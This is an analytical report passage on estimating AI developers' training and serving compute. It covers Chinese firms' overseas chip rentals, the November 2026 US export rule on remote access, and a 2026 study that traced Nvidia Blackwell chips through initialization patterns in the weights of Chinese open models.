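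Dean's 40% for training runs matches the free share assumed for Developer A, but he expected 60% of that 40% to go to post-training, including reinforcement learning. That leaves 16% of the fleet for pretraining, the part the compute formula measures. With that share, Developer A's run would have taken more than two years. Compared with any of these sources, 40% is a generous assumption for a whole year, though less so for the months of the run alone.

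### Estimating the serving load

An analyst can estimate how many chips a developer needed for its users from the traffic it handled:

serving chips = tokens per second at the busiest time ÷ tokens per second per chip

Input and output tokens need separate calculations because a chip can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time, which is slower.

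DeepSeek published enough data to test the method. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's own account, covers 24 hours in late February 2025. Over that period, DeepSeek's services took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. Of the input tokens, 342 billion repeated text already stored in a cache, so the chips had to process only the other 266 billion.

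For the speed per chip, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test of open-source serving software on H100s. A server of eight chips read 52,300 tokens a second or wrote 22,300. DeepSeek's average load would then need:

Input: 266×10^9 ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 52,300 ≈ 59 servers

Output: 168×10^9 ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 22,300 ≈ 87 servers

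Total: 146 servers, or about 1,170 chips

DeepSeek used 1,814 H800s on average and 2,224 at the peak, which was 1.23 times the average. Applying that factor to the estimate gives about 1,430 chips at the peak, 36% too few. The estimate may be low because H800s have slower links than H100s, and because a test with a steady stream of similar requests will usually run faster than a service that has to keep spare capacity for sudden demand. If the analyst hadn't known about the cache and had counted all 608 billion input tokens, the average would have come out at about 1,770 chips, close to the true figure only because the extra tokens would have offset the overestimate of each chip's speed.

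The speed per chip is the weakest input, since it depends on how quickly each user gets an answer. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and a peak of 1,376 across all the configurations it tested. At 50 tokens a second per user, an H200 manages 982, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, so its larger and faster memory probably explains most of that thirteenfold difference. (In an 8-bit format R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes, more than the memory of eight H100s.)

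Long prompts also slow chips down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusts the result to match 111 measured runs of its predecessor. With 128,000-token prompts, the chips would generate one-fortieth as many tokens per second as with 8,000-token prompts. A developer's total token count is therefore a poor guide to how much chip time it uses for inference unless it also discloses the typical prompt length.

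Measurements of serving speed go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore served about 1.8 times as much, so an analyst using the previous year's speed would overestimate the number of serving chips and overstate any gap between the estimated training compute and what the declared chips could supply.

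Developers can also serve users on chips that are weak at training. Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, got 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens a second from a server of H20s, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). That is between a quarter and a third of the H100 speeds, though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's peak speed. The prompts were about twice as long, which probably lowered the H20 figures. At those rates, DeepSeek's average load would have needed about 4,200 H20s. If Developer A had the 10,000 H20s from the earlier example, it could probably have served that traffic without using any H100s.

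### Moving chips from serving to training

A developer can shift chips from serving or research to a final run for a few months, so the free share depends on the developer's choices. DeepSeek does this on a small scale every day, cutting the number of servers that run its models at night and using the rest for research and training. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The share can also change a lot between models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, even though its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

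Developer A could therefore have given its run 80% of its chips and finished in 157 days, even if only 40% were normally free. An analyst who subtracts a typical share for other work and treats the shortfall as proof of hidden chips is assuming that Developer A didn't do this.

The main limit on how many chips a developer can move to training is the serving load, because a company that kept its users during the run must have kept enough chips to serve them. If Developer A had the same traffic as DeepSeek in February 2025 and was equally efficient, it would need 2,224 chips at the peak, leaving 5,776, or 72% of the stock. The run would then take at least 174 days, even if the developer ran no experiments.

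Chips that are idle only at night add little training capacity. DeepSeek's peak use exceeded its average by 410 chips, and Developer A's run would take almost seven years on that many. Chips that are idle at night are more useful for small experiments and for generating synthetic data, which a developer can stop and restart.

Developers also don't control some of the chips that serve their models. Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI, but it also runs OpenAI's models in its own products, and OpenAI can't train on the chips Microsoft uses for that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes such third-party use from the compute that a developer directly buys and controls. An analyst who counted a partner's servers in the declared stock would overstate how flexible the free share is.

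Moving chips away from inference also costs money. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute, so it loses sales with every chip it takes from customers. A developer that cut its serving capacity for months would probably have to raise prices or limit usage, and outsiders would notice. If neither happened, the analyst has some reason to doubt that the developer moved many chips, though a company with few users would have little serving capacity to cut.

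### A national budget from the demand side

Nick Corvino applied the same kind of budget to the whole of China for ChinaTalk. Instead of counting chips, he estimated the work that China's AI industry does and calculated the chips it would take:

1. He estimated the load from each kind of inference and added them up, which gave 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Business customers were the largest group, at about 50,000. He was least sure of the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems.
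2. He assumed that chips installed for inference are busy 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. For training, he started with V3's 2.79 million chip-hours, raised it by half, and scaled it up to cover the country's major and smaller developers, state bodies, and video and image models. He got 298 million chip-hours a year. If a training chip works four months a year at 80% utilisation, it provides 2,336 hours, so China needs 128,000.
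4. The two groups add up to about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which he treats as the minimum.
5. He divided that by 20%, his estimate of the share of all the chips China has bought that are working at any moment, and got about 2.8 million.

The last step divides the minimum by 20%, which multiplies it by five. The 20% comes from conversations and other people's estimates. With 10% the answer is 5.6 million, and with 30% it is 1.9 million. ChinaTalk gave some independent support for a low percentage in March 2025, when it described a surplus of chips in China after many companies had stopped training new models. However, it expected the surplus to end by the middle of that year.

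Step 5 also seems to count some idle time twice, because it divides 558,000 chips by 20% and the 558,000 already includes idle chips. If 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, only the working chips should be divided by 20%. There are 237,000 of these for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training, which gives a total stock of about 1.4 million chips. Corvino's 2.8 million is right only if the 20% means something else, such as the share of purchased chips that China has put into regular service. Four out of five purchased chips would then be in transit, in reserve or not yet running, which is hard to believe of an industry that complains of shortages.

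A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article raised the opposite objection, that Corvino's inference figure is too low. Chinese officials reportedly claim that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, which the reader calculated would take 7.3 million H100-equivalents. That matches the rate Corvino used for business customers, about 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour. DeepSeek's servers handled about 18 million per chip-hour, including cached input, and at that rate 140 trillion tokens a day would need only about 330,000 chips. Most Chinese services are probably less efficient than DeepSeek's, but the token count alone can't show that Corvino's figure is too low.

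ChinaTalk's supply-side count also came to about 2.8 million. According to ChinaTalk, the two analysts compared results only after they had finished, so neither adjusted his figure to match the other's. The agreement makes it less likely that either estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but it doesn't show that 2.8 million is accurate. An equally defensible alternative to the 20% would have put the two estimates a million or more apart. Corvino accepts that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

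The match isn't evidence that Chinese developers understate their compute either, because Corvino assumed that they do when he raised V3's chip-hours by half. A national total also doesn't show which chips could train a large model. Corvino thinks training needs China's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so the country could have plenty of inference capacity but too few chips for training.

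Corvino suggests that estimates of demand could help show how much computing power Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. The supply-side count puts remote use of chips in other countries at about 1.0 million H100-equivalents, which is smaller than the uncertainty in his total. Finding out whether Developer A rented chips abroad therefore requires evidence about particular data centres and contracts.

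## Checking whether rented overseas chips fill the gap

A developer can train a model on rented chips in a foreign data centre. Because it never bought or imported those chips, they don't appear in its export licences, its country's customs records or a statement of what it owns. Developer A could have declared its 8,000 H100s truthfully and still have trained on 11,100.

Renting is the first innocent explanation to test because it is common and can account for a gap of almost any size. It is also easier to check than a claim of unusually high utilisation, because a developer that rented chips should have a contract and invoices.

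### What the missing chips would cost

On a 90-day run, Developer A's shortfall comes to:

3,100 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 6.7 million chip-hours

Renting the chips at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $13 million to $20 million. SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in August 2026, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), and at that price the rental would cost about $16 million. Buying the same chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost $97 million.

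The $16 million figure is based on the assumption that the rented and declared chips were used together in a single run and that no time was lost between sites. The table shows other possibilities.

| Arrangement for a 90-day run | Rented H100s | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips cover the shortfall, no loss between sites | 3,100 | 6.7 million | $16 million |
| The same, with 15% of chip time lost between sites | 5,100 | 11 million | $26 million |
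| The whole run uses rented chips | 11,100 | 24 million | $56 million |
| Rented chips cover the shortfall for 150 trillion tokens | 25,000 | 54 million | $127 million |

The third arrangement may be the most practical because the developer can do the whole training run in one place and keep its own chips free to serve users.

Rental prices vary a lot. A five-year lease that Tencent reportedly signed with Oracle works out at about $1.60 per chip-hour, though neither company has said which chips it covered. Renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). If Developer A had rented B300s at $7.19 an hour and run them at 18% to 35% of their BF16 peak, the missing work would have cost between $21 million and $41 million.

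A 90-day lease would probably cost more per hour than a one-year lease. Chinese customers may also face harsher terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a CNBC source who described a proposal for the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. A company with $250 million of chips could still probably have afforded most of these arrangements, so cost is not a reason to dismiss renting.

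### Reported rentals by Chinese companies

Several reported deals are far larger than Developer A's shortfall. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, in 500 racks of 72, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. By Nvidia's specifications, these chips would have the computing power of about 91,000 H100s. Aolani Cloud would own and run the $2.5 billion cluster, and Nvidia said it had no objection.

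Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, but an Aolani spokesperson said the company was operating only about $100 million of hardware, a twenty-fifth of what the planned 36,000-chip cluster would cost. In *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the plan, which the Wall Street Journal had reported from unnamed sources. An analyst checking a ByteDance model would need to know how many of the 36,000 chips were running when ByteDance trained it.

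A reported lease isn't enough reason to add chips to a developer's total, as Tencent's deal with Oracle shows. The Financial Times reported on 30 September that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia for five years. The deal was worth about $7 billion, with about 30% due at the start. On 4 November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after US officials objected. Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation, and neither company responded to its questions (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). An October estimate of Tencent's chips that included these 100,000 would have needed correcting. Tencent had also made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

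Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose inventory fell about 50,000 chips short of its reported imports, is a harder case. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says the company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that site could hold about 68,000 H100-equivalents. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. If Developer A had rented from a provider like this, an invoice could explain its gap without showing whether the chips were in Malaysia or had been smuggled into China.

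On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had accessed GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. His main accusation was that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3, an open-weights model it had announced the week before, on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* combines the two server claims, as if Moonshot had acquired the servers in Thailand. The difference matters because US rules already restricted sales of such chips to Chinese companies anywhere, while renting time on another company's chips in Thailand was widely thought to be legal.

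The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Its published reply addressed intellectual property but not the chips. Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, according to Hamit (2026), *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. None of these reports gives the number of chips or the dates when Moonshot used them, so the allegation can't yet explain a gap between K3's estimated training compute and Moonshot's declared chips, or show that one exists. Traces in a model's weights may suggest which chips trained it, but they can't show who owned the chips.

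Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot has since discussed leasing clusters of at least 8,000 chips in Europe, mainly for inference, and also asked about training. Running at 18% to 35% of their peak BF16 throughput, 8,000 B200s could finish Developer A's run in 55 to 107 days.

Chips rented for inference can also help explain a gap, because they free a developer's own chips for training. That would not be enough for Developer A, since a 90-day run needs 3,100 more chips than its full declared stock.

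### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. She reached the upper figure by elimination:

1. Epoch AI's data show that chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
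3. Subtracting the capacity set aside for leading US developers leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI lists as "Other" leaves about 9 million available to rent.

The lower figure, 670,000, is the total of the rentals that King found in press reports and company statements, so it omits any that neither source mentioned. The upper figure, 9 million, would require Chinese companies to rent every available chip in the world. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower end, if the press reports are accurate.

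An analyst shouldn't treat the range as a 90% range and take the middle. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2.5 million, but King's method gives no reason to think that figure is the most likely.

ChinaTalk's April simulation put remote use at about 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Its November model gives about 1.2 million in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size ChinaTalk considers large enough to train the most advanced models. That would be a third of all the computing power Chinese companies can use for such training, though ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. Developer A's 3,100 chips would be about 0.25% of the 1.2 million.

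Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate that sites in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. An investigator looking for Developer A's rented cluster could start with the three Johor sites, though 3,100 H100s would also fit in a site too small for Epoch AI to track.

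### The law before November 2026

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS did not expressly say whether this covered chips that stayed in a third country while a Chinese company rented time on them. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover cloud computing services because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

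The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing worldwide, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the warning BIS issued instead. Supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms would be a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The warning put some pressure on cloud companies but was not a general ban, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that rentals of overseas chips were neither clandestine nor illicit.

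BIS now says that part of the restriction was already in force. On its reading, suppliers needed a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. Suppose Developer A, which is headquartered in China, rented 3,100 chips in Malaysia in early 2026. If the data centre had 10,000 chips, the rental would have been legal even on BIS's reading. If it had 5,000, the exporter could have broken the rules by supplying the chips for Developer A's use. The rented chips would explain the gap in either case.

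### What the new rule requires

The rule that BIS published in November 2026 adds a section, 744.24, to the export regulations. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and several law firms have described how it works:

1. The test is how much computing power a data centre provides to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent there. Linked data centres that share work count together, and so does access through an intermediary.
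2. If the total is above 12 million TPP, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to the data centre needs a licence. Developer A's 3,100 H100s would come to about 49 million TPP, four times the threshold.
3. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence before it starts renting them out on this scale, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one, which takes them to 17 February 2027.
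4. Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and keep records of the checks. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.
5. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient that it will need one if it later rents them out in this way, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

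BIS will review applications case by case. A data centre can still provide Chinese companies with up to about 760 H100s without this licence. On 760 chips, the work missing from Developer A's 90-day run would take about a year. Five separate data centres providing about 620 chips each could finish it in 90 days, but BIS would probably count them as linked if they were all working on one training run.

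The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. ChinaTalk raises concerns about this exemption because one customer, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites. Recommendation is a large part of ByteDance's business, and someone would have to verify that the chips did nothing else. ChinaTalk also says the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, although it expects BIS to clarify this.

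There are also doubts about the rule's legal basis and enforcement. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule.

For models trained after the deadline, a large rental by a Chinese developer should leave a licence record. If there is no licence, rented chips could still explain the gap, but the rental would suggest a breach of the licensing rules.

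### Records that would confirm a rental

| Record | What it shows | Who has it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease contract | The chips reserved, their location and the dates | Developer, cloud company and any intermediary | Anyone the developer shows it to, or a regulator with power over one of the parties |
| Invoices and payments | The chip-hours billed | The same companies and their auditors | The same people, while investors usually see only totals |
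| Usage logs | How many chips ran which jobs, and when | Cloud company, and sometimes the developer | Inspectors, if the cloud company cooperates or the law compels it |
| Customer checks and supplier reports | Who the tenants are and who owns them | Data centres and chip suppliers | BIS |

A contract and an invoice can show that Developer A reserved and paid for chips, but only a usage log can show that it used them for training. For the 90-day run, the log would have to record about 279,000 H100-days of work, or the equivalent on another chip, before the model's release. Developer A could edit its own copies of these records, so confirmation from the cloud company is stronger evidence.

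King writes that if cloud companies track how much they rent to Chinese companies, they don't share the figure publicly or, as far as she knows, with the US government. In April ChinaTalk called for customer-identification rules to address this, and BIS's new checks partly meet that demand. Nvidia may also hold useful records, since Southeast Asian companies that want to join its cloud partner programme must now use its Fleet Intelligence tracking, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia has told its partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia hasn't confirmed the quota, which would apply only to new leases.

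Outsiders have to rely on public information. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Reuters read more than 50 public tenders and found 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted technology through cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud service, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries, so a search of Amazon's direct customers might have missed them. This method works for universities and state bodies, but private developers don't usually publish tenders.

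Company accounts are less specific. Infobae reports that Tencent's capital spending rose 176% to 53 billion renminbi (about $7.9 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of advance payments for computing. The total doesn't show which chips Tencent paid for or what it trained on them. Since accounts and tenders may not mention a particular lease, finding nothing in them is weak evidence that a developer didn't rent.

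### Counting the same chips twice

A rented chip has an owner and a user, and both may declare it. Suppose Developer A rents 3,100 chips from a cloud company that owns 10,000. If Developer A declares every chip it owns or rents and the cloud company declares every chip it owns, adding the two figures counts the 3,100 rented chips twice.

| Who counts the rented chips | Developer A | Cloud company | Total |
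|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11,100 | 10,000 | 21,100 |
| The owner only | 8,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| The user only | 11,100 | 6,900 | 18,000 |

Only 18,000 chips exist in this example. Epoch AI's data on who has AI chips uses the owner-only rule, so it attributes computing power that a developer rents to the cloud company. This avoids double counting in a national or global total, but an analyst checking one model needs the user-only count. An owner-only dataset would list 8,000 chips for Developer A and leave out the rented chips that explain its gap.

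Double counting can also hide a real gap. If Developer A's 8,000 declared chips already included the 3,100 rented ones, an analyst who saw the lease and added them again would get 11,100, just enough for a 90-day run. The developer would have had only 8,000 chips, 4,900 of its own and 3,100 rented. Before adding any rental, the analyst has to find out whether "8,000" means chips owned, chips used or chips installed at the developer's own sites.

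The same problem arises between countries. ChinaTalk's total for China includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad, so adding it to a count of chips located in Malaysia would count some chips twice. But if Malaysia reported only chips used by Malaysian companies and China reported only chips on its own territory, neither total would include the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

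Short leases can also cause overcounting. If a cloud company rented the same 3,100 chips to four developers in a year, for about 90 days each, and each developer declared them, the chips would appear as 12,400. A chip register that recorded each user and the dates of use, as well as the owner, would prevent this.

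## The 2026 study of Nvidia chip traces in Chinese models

A model's published weights can also contain evidence of the type of chip its developer used. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the independent research group Unemployment Labs, reported that six open-weights models from four Chinese developers contain number patterns characteristic of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exports of those chips to China need a US licence, and DePue knew of no reported licence for any of the four companies, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

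All six models have come out since April 2026. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, lists DePue's result for each:

| Model | Developer | Matching chips | Rerun on a physical Blackwell chip | AMD chips ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
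| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | No | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |

Earlier models from the same developers have the pattern of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, H800 and H200.

### How starting values depend on the chip

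Before training begins, software gives every weight a random-looking starting value. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, calculates these values from a number called the seed, and the same seed and settings always give the same values. A chip splits the calculation among thousands of parallel threads. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers and writes them to regularly spaced positions in the weights.

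The interval depends on the number of workers. In DePue's simplified example, 48 workers share the job, and worker 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, worker 1 produces the same three numbers but writes them to positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who can work out the seed and the interval from the finished weights can therefore tell how many workers the chip had.

On an Nvidia chip, the number of workers depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors, the identical processing blocks that make up the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that each block runs 2,048 threads when the set of weights is large. If the simplified example scales up directly, the three layouts are:

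| Chips | Processing blocks | Workers | Position of worker 1's second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 |

The layouts are the same for the first 270,336 values because no worker writes a second value until after that point, so only later values can be used to tell the chips apart.

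*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) had already reported this effect. It describes a way for an auditor to repeat a training run on a different type of chip, which works only if both chips draw the same random numbers. The T40, an older chip, drew different numbers from the other chips when a request exceeded 40,960 values, as it would if it had 40,960 workers. The researchers solved this for the random numbers needed during training by drawing them in batches of 40,960 or fewer and joining the batches. A developer that made its starting weights this way would probably leave no trace of the chip type.

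### Why some starting values survive

Training changes most weights too much for anyone to recover their starting values directly. The main exceptions are weights for tokens that never appeared in the training text, like the spare rows that Zhang and colleagues found in Qwen3.8. Some of these rows keep their exact starting values. Other weights keep a weak correlation with theirs.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) supplies separate evidence that training doesn't erase a model's starting point. It compares models that began from different seeds and finds that each has a distinct statistical fingerprint in its behaviour. After training on about 10 billion tokens, every model still matched its own starting version, with less than a 1% probability of a match that strong by chance. Two models trained on the same text in the same order still had different fingerprints.

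V4-Flash was trained on about 3,200 times as many tokens as these short runs. The fingerprints also identify a model's seed but not its chips. They make DePue's premise more plausible, but his evidence about hardware has to come from his own tests.

### DePue's tests

DePue had to find the seed and the layout together, because the wrong value of either gives the wrong numbers. His search worked roughly as follows:

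1. Choose weights that are likely to have kept their starting values.
2. For each combination of seed and layout, calculate the numbers that PyTorch would have put there.
3. Measure how closely they correlate with the published weights.
4. Test the best combination on other weights that played no part in the search.

He searched about six trillion combinations, so some will match well by luck, and the usual standards for statistical significance are far too weak. His statistical model put the best accidental match at about 8 standard deviations above random variation. That seems right, because the largest of six trillion draws from a bell curve is typically a little over 7 standard deviations from the centre. The best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations.

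Weights don't have to be perfectly preserved to produce scores that high. The usual score for a correlation r across n values is r × √n, so a correlation of only 0.05 scores 50 if the analyst compares a million weights. Such high scores rule out luck as a serious explanation for any of the six results, but a mistake in the method could still explain them.

To test the method, DePue applied it to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and its results matched their disclosures every time. That record is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Testing many more models this way would be difficult because few developers disclose their training hardware, as Hugging Face found in its audit.

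DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek's V3 and V4-Flash. In the strongest test, DePue ran unmodified PyTorch with that seed on a real H100 and a real B300. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's preserved starting values, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The B300 could not reproduce V3's values. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which have the same layout as the H100.

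For V4-Flash, the results were reversed. The B300 reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows DePue had selected, and the H100 reproduced none of the preserved rows. Of the other 24 rows, 16 were highly correlated with the B300's output and training had partly altered 8. Some accounts, such as ASCII.jp's *中国AI企業、NVIDIAの規制対象GPUを使用か 元OpenAI研究者らが分析結果を公開*, add the 16 to the 445 and report 461 reproduced rows. Changing the seed by one eliminated the match.

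DePue also rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 of the preserved rows he tested in Kimi K3. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) describes the reproduced rows as very highly correlated rather than identical. Thirteen rows are far fewer than 445, but each contains many values, so the match is still strong. The results for the other four models depend on calculated layouts, without a rerun on a Blackwell chip.

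### The AMD alternative

DePue found only one other chip that could produce the Blackwell layouts, AMD's MI300X, which normally has 304 processing blocks. When he set a physical MI300X to use only 148 or 152 of them, it reproduced both patterns.

For V4-Flash he could tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips, because the two sometimes give slightly different results for the same calculation. The results differ for 377 of the preserved values. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them.

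DePue could not make this distinction for the other five models. He thinks AMD is very unlikely, since a developer would have had to switch off about half of every chip in the same way across the whole cluster that created the weights, and nobody would normally give up half of a chip's speed. The Vanguard adds that these AMD chips are also subject to US export restrictions, so the developers would still have used restricted hardware if DePue is wrong about the maker.

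### What the Hopper results mean

DePue's method identifies a layout that several chips can share, so it can't tell a B200 from a B300, or an H100 from an H800 or H200. This matters more for Hopper than for Blackwell, because Chinese companies bought many H800s legally, while the United States has restricted the H100 since 2022. A Hopper pattern is therefore consistent with either lawful purchase or smuggling.

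The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all have the Hopper pattern. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, lists these companies as exceptions to the reliance on Blackwell. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a developer could create its starting weights on H800s, train on Blackwells, and still publish a model with the Hopper pattern.

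### From starting values to training

DePue's evidence concerns the chips that created the starting weights, which may not be the ones that trained the model. Creating the weights takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in total, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*, and one server could generate that many random numbers quickly. By themselves, the patterns show only that each developer, or somebody working for it, had access to a few Blackwell chips.

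DePue's wording varies. Claburn, in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, quotes him as writing that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models". The Vanguard quotes a more careful passage, where he writes that the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Several news reports dropped the distinction. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, first reports the claim that the models were trained on restricted chips, and only later says that they may not have been trained on them entirely.

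It is still reasonable to infer that a model was trained on the type of chip that created its starting weights. Developers usually create the weights on the cluster that will train them, and switching chips straight afterwards would be extra work for no obvious benefit. A developer that wanted to hide its Blackwells would create the weights on a permitted chip.

Some developers might have had other reasons to switch. V4 was reportedly trained in part on Huawei's Ascend chips, possibly after pretraining on Blackwells. That would fit the best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models.

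A model can also inherit its pattern from an earlier model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by further training K3, so the Blackwell pattern in K3.1-Pro doesn't show that Moonshot used Blackwells a second time. The six models therefore represent at most five separate pretraining runs. Mahadik reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code uses older weights with the Hopper pattern but that a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot may have added that part later, on newer chips.

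The weights also do not show where the chips were, who owned them, or how the developers got access to them. Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad under most readings of the rules then in force, and US officials had already accused Moonshot of using some in Thailand.

Developers can also remove the evidence. In February 2026 a senior US official predicted that DeepSeek would do so before releasing its next model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). DeepSeek apparently left the traces in V4-Flash and V4-Pro, but DePue could find none in the later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed them, or may have changed how it creates or trains its weights for unrelated reasons. Now that the method is public, any developer can remove the clearest evidence by overwriting its model's unused rows with new random numbers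 before publishing it. The fainter correlations in other weights would be harder to erase.

### How many Blackwell chips?

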